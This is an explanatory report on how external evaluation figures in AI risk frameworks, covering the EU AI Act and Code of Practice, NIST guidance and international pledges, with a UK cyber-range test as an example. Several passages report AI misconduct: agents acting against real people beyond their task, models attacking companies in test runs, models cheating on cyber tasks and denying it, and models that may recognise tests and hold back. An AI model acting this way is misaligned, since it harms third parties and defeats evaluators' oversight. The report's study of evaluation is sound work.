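# Third-party and external evaluation in AI risk management frameworks

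## What external evaluation is and why risk frameworks provide for it

In an external evaluation, someone outside the company that developed an AI model tests the model or the measures meant to prevent its misuse. Governments and international bodies have written frameworks for how developers should manage the risks of their most capable models, and most of these frameworks include some role for outsiders. They differ considerably in who the outsiders are, what they get to see and who controls their findings.

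A recent example is the test in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional company's network, with the single goal of taking administrative control of the part that holds the company's research. AISI had planted no weakness for the models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older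 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI listed several conditions that made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company would be. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm, and it had no real users or cloud services. A mistake in a router's set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results, so it treats them as a minimum.

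### Four activities

AISI measured a capability without trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so the result does not show how much of this skill a member of the public could get out of the released model. Evaluating a model, in this sense, means finding out what it can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it.

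Red-teaming is adversarial. The glossary in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in collaboration with the developer. A red team that works on safeguards acts as an attacker, for example by trying to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the AI Security Institute (AISI) red team took minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later generation. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

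An audit examines the company. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party checks whether an organisation's statements are accurate or whether the organisation meets applicable standards. An auditor might check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its safety policy, or whether its figure for training compute is correct. An audit needs a claim or standard to check against, but a model test does not. A company with a lax policy can therefore pass an audit of that policy and still release a dangerous model. Good test results also don't show that a company followed its own policy.

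People also study AI systems without being asked by the developer. An academic might probe a chatbot through an ordinary account, or a customer might accidentally find a prompt that switches off its refusals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists academics and external researchers, and separately users and the public, alongside third-party evaluators and auditors. Uninvited researchers use many of the same methods as a hired red team, but they have no agreement with the developer. Without one, they have only the access the public has and no assurance that the developer will not close their accounts or sue.

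An evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs the model without its safeguards, a red team needs the safeguards switched on, and an auditor needs documents and interviews with staff. A researcher working without the developer's invitation mostly needs the developer not to interfere.

### Who the evaluators are

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that supplies the thing being tested, a second-party assessment from someone with an interest in using it, and a third-party assessment from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. OpenAI's own tests of its models are first-party, and much of the testing still is, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November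 2026. A bank that tries out a model before buying it makes a second-party assessment, and Zero Energy was a third-party test.

Usage is looser in AI, where people sometimes call a contractor's work "second-party" because the developer pays for it, and sometimes call any outsider a "third party". The term "external evaluator" avoids this ambiguity because it covers anyone outside the developer who tests a model or its safeguards, whether or not the developer invited them.

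External evaluators include government institutes such as AISI and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Specialist organisations include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit; SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology; and Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit and looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Commercial firms also evaluate models. One of them, Gray Swan, runs a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks and says that it pays for the tracker and controls the findings itself, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model performed worst in the tracker's test of hidden malicious instructions. University researchers make up much of the rest of the field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators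 test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, put the field at a few dozen organisations globally.

### Kinds of framework and the models they cover

Frameworks differ most in what happens to developers who ignore them. Developers face no consequences for ignoring voluntary guidance such as NIST AI 800-1. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but the EU AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A statute binds the parties it names, which may not include the developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California's governor signed one law in 2026 that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry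 of evaluators. International pledges are among the least binding frameworks. One example is a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations, which the Finnish foreign ministry says nearly 30 countries have backed.

The American guidance and the European law also cover different models. NIST AI 800-1 applies to dual-use foundation models, as defined in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in the month the draft appeared. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful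 cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards that block these uses.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 51 classifies such a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

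So the American category turns on performance at dangerous tasks and the European one on closeness to the frontier, with computing power as the stand-in. They come apart in the middle of the market. Take a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations,

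about a quarter of the European threshold. If a competent engineer could easily tune this model into an expert finder of software vulnerabilities, it would be a dual-use foundation model, yet it would carry no presumption of systemic risk in Europe. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that was mediocre at everything dangerous, and hard to improve, would land the other way round. The kinds of harm differ too. Systemic risk in the Act extends to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and it takes in accidents. NIST AI 800-1 deals only with deliberate misuse, and within that only with marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already there.

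### The case for outsiders, and against

Put as an argument, the case for giving outsiders a role has three premises:

1. Developers have an interest in how the tests of their own models come out.
2. Some of the expertise needed to find the dangers lies outside the developers.
3. A claim that nobody else can check deserves less trust than one that somebody can.

Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer competes on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether its own system is too risky to release, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Developers do have the most insight into a model's design and baseline capabilities, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges, and this is the usual objection to external evaluation. But they can share what they know, and knowing a model well does not remove their interest in a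 good result. The objection is stronger when outside evaluators get too little time to learn the model. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and got four. A voluntary standard among evaluators describes 20 or more business days as often necessary.

External evaluators have interests too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the two evaluator laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. A developer's conflict of interest is therefore a reason to use an outside evaluator only to the extent that the evaluator has less at stake, which is why the EU Code adds a test of independence.

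Weapons are the clearest example of a risk that may call for outside expertise. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that information about chemical and biological threats may be closely guarded, so a developer may have no access to the people who could judge how much its model adds to those threats. There is also some evidence that outside evaluators find problems. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes identified safety issues before release and that developers then fixed them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, and the example does not show how many of those issues the developers' own staff would have caught.

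One objection to external evaluation is that outsiders create security risks of their own, since everyone who handles a model without safeguards could leak it or lose control of it. The best example comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident from earlier that year. AI agents that had internet access for a cyber test took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most evaluation work, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. AISI describes its incident as one of several across the sector, and developers had similar accidents in 2026, so the danger seems to come from testing dangerous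 capabilities at all, wherever the testing happens. Each extra site still adds to the danger, which is a good reason to hold evaluators to a security standard but a weaker reason to keep them out.

Brundage and colleagues argue that trust in a developer requires an expert to review the relevant details on the public's behalf. The developer could in principle publish everything and let readers judge, but many of these details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Expert review works only if the expert's methods are good enough to settle the matter, and a serious objection is that they may not be.

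### How much a test can tell

The U.S. AI Safety Institute called its own approaches "nascent" in January 2025. More than a year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR in the autumn of 2026 that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, also told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds new sources of variance.

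Some of the difficulty in evaluating models comes from the models themselves. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching, because the models are becoming so aware of their situation. When AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

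These problems affect failures more than successes. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do what Zero Energy required, router mistake included, even if the model knew it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked the skill, or it may have had too small a budget or the wrong tools. The U.S. AI Safety Institute does allow one inference from failure, which is that a model probably cannot do a dangerous task if it fails a much easier test. That inference holds only if the model was trying, so it is invalid when a model recognises a test and holds back. Failure on such a test is also the result a developer hopes for before a release.

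A developer's own tests have the same weaknesses as external ones, and in both cases a passed test should not be treated as certification that a model is safe. Bauer-Kahan worries about companies that test for show, to reassure the public. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, still counts evaluation results among the best evidence on the safety of these models, and Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. It seems right both that the evidence from evaluations is thin and that little else is available.

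### Three hard cases

If a developer pays a security firm to attack its safeguards before a release, the firm is red-teaming as an external evaluator, but it is less clear whether it counts as a third party. Payment alone doesn't settle this, since companies also pay their financial auditors. It matters more whether the developer can edit the report, suppress it, or decline to rehire the firm because of unwelcome findings. Under the EU Code's narrower notion of an *independent* external evaluator, financial dependence on the developer would also count against the firm.

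A state institute that evaluates models as a third party has no product to sell and no fee to lose, but it can still depend on the developer for access to the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. AISI nonetheless had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A government that buys the model for its own offices also has an interest in using it, so a test on behalf of those offices would be second-party under the ISO definition.

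A subscriber who finds a flaw by chance is the hardest case to classify as external evaluation. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help with a chemistry assignment, phrase the question oddly, and get an answer the model should have refused to give. This is neither red-teaming, which requires a structured effort, nor an audit, which requires a standard. Strictly, the subscriber has not tested anything and is not yet an external evaluator. NIST AI 800-1 still covers the discovery, because its term "model flaws" includes any weakness that could lead to misuse, and users are among those who can report one. But a useful report usually means trying the prompt again. The subscriber is then testing the safeguards on purpose, and the company's monitoring software may not distinguish them from someone who wants the answer.

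## When the EU and US frameworks call for outside evaluation of a model

A developer that has signed the EU Code can release one of its most capable models without outside testing only if one of two exemptions applies. It must then explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. American federal guidance is voluntary and mostly lets developers choose whether their own staff or outsiders evaluate a model.

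The EU AI Act is less specific than the Code. Article 55(1)(b) requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The AI Office nonetheless describes external evaluators as "a key element" of this work in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A developer that hasn't signed the Code and does all its testing in-house is therefore not clearly in breach of the Act, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were enough.

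Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers external evaluation. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The chapter is relevant only to companies whose models carry systemic risk, and the experts who led its drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

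### What the Code requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside test of a model's hacking skills does not meet it for biological weapons. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

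An adequately qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the relevant risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must have suitable information security and, if it needs confidential commercial information, must agree to protect it. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on qualification and independence. It put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report in October that records positive feedback along with questions and concerns. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

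Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as similarly safe for every risk. It does not have to redo any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

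During training, lighter tests are enough, and these need not involve outsiders. A model that a company uses only internally may never be evaluated externally. This is a significant gap, because models can do harm before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their software attacked other companies during test runs, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

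The evaluators have no veto, so a signatory can still release a model after a damning report if it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable. It must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead, and must attach any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality and to the evaluators' control over publication.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, called for independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final text kept only the external model evaluations. It leaves the developer to work out how a capability could lead to harm and to estimate how likely and severe that harm would be, although much of the disagreement about a model's danger concerns these steps.

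The standard can rise without an amendment, however, because signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. In these evaluations, outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems and staff over an extended period. If the Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risk, a signatory that offered less would find it harder to show that it had followed the Code.

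### When the search for an evaluator fails

One exemption applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it finds nobody, it does not have to postpone the release, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

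The Code does not define "early", but its other provisions suggest a minimum. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting time to negotiate a contract or read the results. A developer that opens its call five weeks before a release does not seem to be searching early, because the successful applicant would have about one week to work.

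The exemption addresses a real problem, since only some of the few dozen organisations in the field will have the right expertise for a particular risk and no financial dependence on the developer. But its wording does not distinguish between a developer that found no suitable evaluator and one that suitable evaluators turned down. Suppose three qualified evaluators answer a call and all withdraw because the developer offers them only four days with the model. A literal reading would exempt the developer, since it searched and failed to appoint anyone. The better reading is that the exemption does not cover a developer whose offer no competent evaluator could accept, because the Code entitles evaluators to adequate time and resources, and its recitals call for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

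Measure 7.4 requires signatories to address external evaluation in the Model Report, the safety report they file with the AI Office for each model. The report must explain the choice of independent external evaluator or, if none took part, justify how the developer met the conditions for an exemption. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but it can accept a delay of up to 15 business days from a developer who acts in good faith and immediately files an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead, including any input from external evaluators, but it doesn't have to include the justification under Measure 7.4. As a result, a model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office learns why it had no external evaluation.

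The public may not learn this information. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Under the other exemption, a developer does not have to commission outside tests of a model that is no more dangerous than one already accepted. The Code calls the accepted model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the models one risk at a time, so a new model could be exempt for manipulation but still need outside evaluation for cyberattacks.

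In a hypothetical case, one developer has three models, A, B and C, and the risk being assessed is cyberattacks. Model A was on the market before the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and no outsider has tested it. On a benchmark of hacking skill, A scores 60, B scores 61 and C scores 62. A one-point difference is within the benchmark's negligible margin of error, and all three models score the same on general capabilities.

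The first step is to ask whether A can be a reference model. Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model, which the Code assumes for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

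Model A meets the first condition by its date alone and the second because the developer built it. It also meets the third unless something has gone wrong with it in use. Outside testing is not a condition, so A qualifies.

The developer next compares B with A under Appendix 2.2. It must not foresee any materially different way in which B could contribute to a cyberattack. B's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, for general capabilities and for hacking in particular, must be no higher than A's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If B has the same safeguards as A and no unusual new tools, it passes, and the developer can release it without outside evaluation for this risk, but must justify the comparison in the Model Report. The same weights with weaker safeguards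 might not pass, because the Code compares particular versions of models, including their safeguards.

Model C is a harder case because its score is two points above A's, which is outside the margin of error. However, Appendix 2.2 lets a developer disregard "minor increases in capabilities" over the reference model if they result in no material increase in risk. C might therefore pass against A, but the developer would have to argue that this exception applies. Against B, C is only one point ahead and passes on its score alone. A developer would therefore prefer to use B as the reference, but it is unclear whether it may do so.

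B came out after July 2025, so it can be a reference model only if it "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Arguably it did, because the developer went through every step that the Code prescribed for B, which was exempt from outside evaluation. But under another passage of Appendix 2.2, a developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process if its model's reference model later loses that status. This wording suggests that the exempted tests are parts of the full process, in which case B has not completed it.

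On the first reading, small increases can accumulate. Each model becomes the reference for the next, as B does for C, and each scores one point above the last. The tenth successor to A would score 70, and no outsider would have tested any of the eleven models for this risk. On the second reading, the developer must compare every new model with A or with another model that went through the whole process, so the total increase has to be small. The second reading seems to fit the Code's wording and purpose better, but the text does not settle the question and sets no limit on the total increase since the last outside test.

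Several other provisions would slow such a chain:

- The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error.
- The tenth model must still give no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are materially higher than those of its reference model.
- The AI Office receives a justification each time and could reject the reasoning once it saw the pattern.

The first two of these still compare a model with its immediate reference model, so they would be poor at catching slow drift. The third depends on the AI Office checking earlier models in the chain of references.

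If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to complete the parts of the assessment skipped for those models. This could take longer in a chain, where C relied on B and B relied on A. If A lost its status, the developer would have six months to deal with B, and if B then failed its new tests, another six months might begin for C. C could stay on sale throughout, unless its risks were no longer acceptable.

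A benchmark also cannot distinguish models well when they score near its maximum. If A and B both score 99 out of 100, the benchmark cannot show that B is much better at hacking. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out the worst cases. It helps less with a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, since hiding its abilities would make the model look similarly safe.

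At the current pace of progress, the exemption probably won't help developers much with their flagship models. After AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, OpenAI could hardly present GPT-6 Astra as similarly safe to GPT-5.6 Sol with regard to cyberattacks. The exemption is a more natural fit for smaller and cheaper models, where it makes sense because evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on frontier models.

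### The Commission's power to evaluate models itself

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its own power to evaluate general-purpose models, whether or not the developer signed the Code. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, whether or not that information is sufficient. In both cases it first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also open a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting access.

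*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can demand access to a model. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components the Commission wants and a time limit. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for any level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The AI Act itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supported the broader list when it commented on the draft rules in April.

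The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel that advises it under the Act. It must consider their ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot block the appointment. The Commission can dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert falls short of the criteria in Article 92. These experts work for the Commission, unlike the evaluators whom a signatory appoints under Appendix 3.5. The Commission excluded these experts from its July workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

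A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an interim measure if it finds an apparent infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These powers matter because the Commission otherwise depends on what developers volunteer, as it did in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

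The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August, when it requested information under Article 91 rather than evaluating a model. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, although Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the news that same week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. One set of questions, sent to recipients including OpenAI and Anthropic, covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. The AI Office has begun to check whether developers do what Appendix 3.5 requires. If their answers are insufficient, it can then evaluate a model under Article 92, which Mondaq lists among the expected next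 steps.

How well the Commission can use this power depends on its staff and facilities. In September it was still building secure environments in which to test models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as the UK's AISI does, with higher pay and much faster hiring. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate models but does not require it to test any particular model before release, and developers do not need its approval to release one.

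### What NIST says about outsiders

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. Organisations also consult users, domain experts, people outside the team and affected communities "as necessary", according to their own tolerance for risk.

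In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Its suggested actions under Measure 1.3 include internal and external evaluations, red-teaming and similar exercises. It also suggests checking that the people who run structured human feedback exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model.

The Profile recommends external evaluation as one option, but Ziosi and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it "requires" external assessors. The Profile is voluntary, so it creates no legal obligation. Ziosi and colleagues may mean only that a company must use external assessors if it wants to follow the Profile, as it would have to meet the requirements of a voluntary technical standard. This is also too strong, because Measure 1.3 accepts internal experts as an alternative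 to independent assessors, and companies can choose among the Profile's suggested actions. A company that asked engineers from another product team to assess its chatbot would satisfy the main part of Measure 1.3. This would not satisfy Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, because the engineers work for the developer.

NIST AI 800-1, the draft on misuse, discusses outside evaluators more, but its guidance on using them is similar in strength. The U.S. AI Safety Institute writes in the draft that third-party evaluators and auditors complement the developer's own work and can provide knowledge about public safety risks, help define standards and keep developers accountable. This passage does not tell developers to hire them. For testing a model's capabilities before release, the draft advises developers to consult relevant experts when designing the tests, and to consider involving experts earlier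 by letting them experiment with unfinished versions of the model. The experts do not have to come from outside in either case.

Practice 4.2, on red-teaming safeguards, comes closest to recommending outside evaluation before release. The Institute advises developers to choose a red team for its ability to succeed at the task. Independence from the developer is one of several relevant factors, which also include expertise in the subject, diversity of perspectives and a lack of incentives that conflict with the red team's goal. Suppose a developer can choose between its own team of experienced virologists, who earn a bonus for every safeguard they defeat, and an outside security firm with no knowledge of biology. Under Practice 4.2, it could reasonably choose its own staff. Under the EU Code, the virologists' work would count only as internal testing, and the security firm would not be qualified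 to evaluate a biological risk, so the developer would have to find another outside evaluator.

The American approach has some merit. A red team should find the weaknesses that a real attacker would find, and an independent team that finds nothing because it lacks the skill may give false comfort. But the developer decides how to weigh the factors, and it has an interest in choosing a team that does not look too hard. The draft suggests that the developer record the team's composition, expertise, resources and access, which would let readers judge the choice if the record were published. The recommendations are also optional, since the Institute accepts that they may not suit every case and that other practices may achieve the same objectives.

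### Testing agreements with the US government

The US government also tests models itself, by agreement with their developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced its first such agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the agreements, the Institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would collaborate with the companies on research into evaluating and reducing risks. The Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements with developers.

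Such an agreement can lead to an outside evaluation before release, which NIST's guidance does not require. It also lets a developer draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, some of it classified. But either side can end the agreement. A developer that stopped sharing its models would face no fine like the one in the AI Act, and the government could then test only models the company had already released.

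## International commitments and the frameworks of other countries

Like the United States, other countries often rely on developers' consent. Since 2023, governments have drawn up several international pledges on advanced AI, none of which carries a penalty. Several Asian countries have also written their own frameworks. South Korea's is a statute, but it leaves outside testing largely up to the developer.

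### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to the National Law Review. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the code as voluntary guidance that organisations should follow "in line with a risk-based approach". The first of its 11 actions is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. Developers should do this partly through "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming, at several points and particularly before release. They should also publish reports on significant new releases, with details of their evaluations.

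On paper, this is more demanding than NIST's guidance, which often accepts a company's own experts in place of outsiders. But the code doesn't define "independent" or set a minimum for the time, access or number of risks that an external test should cover. A developer could do nearly all its testing in-house, hire a consultant for one week before release, and say it had used both kinds.

In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code. It is a voluntary questionnaire for developers, and the OECD publishes their answers. Developers report whether they use independent outside expertise to identify and assess risks, and if so how, and whether third parties have a way to report risks and flaws to them.

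A developer can answer no to both questions and still complete the questionnaire. The OECD therefore adds only publicity to the code. Customers and journalists can compare companies' answers, and a false answer could embarrass a company, but readers must rely on the developer's own account.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Meta, which has not signed the EU Code, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the commitments include pledges to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluations. The wording is much firmer on red-teaming than on evaluations.

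The signatories committed to internal and external red-teaming of their frontier models for "severe and novel threats", as part of current best practice. They also agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and their home governments. The evaluation commitment is only to consider results, so a company that has never let an outsider evaluate its model arguably hasn't broken it.

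Signatories also promised to explain publicly how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and whether they follow those frameworks. The last of these is an audit in the sense used here. A company can keep this promise by truthfully stating that no outsider does any of this. It can also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

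### The two statements of 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks".

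Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes the statement as a call for mandatory testing of frontier AI, which is a natural reading, though the wording is ambiguous about who would make testing mandatory. The sentence on testing is addressed to companies and concerns their own protocols, so a company could arguably comply by adopting an internal testing rule that it remained free to change. The separate request to governments is to coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency and widen access to trusted evaluation, with no mention of a law on testing.

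The first signatories came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with the President of the European Commission. One more country had joined by the next day. The Finnish foreign ministry later counted nearly 30 countries backing what is almost certainly the same statement. The United States, China, India, South Korea, Japan, the UK and France did not join at the launch, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

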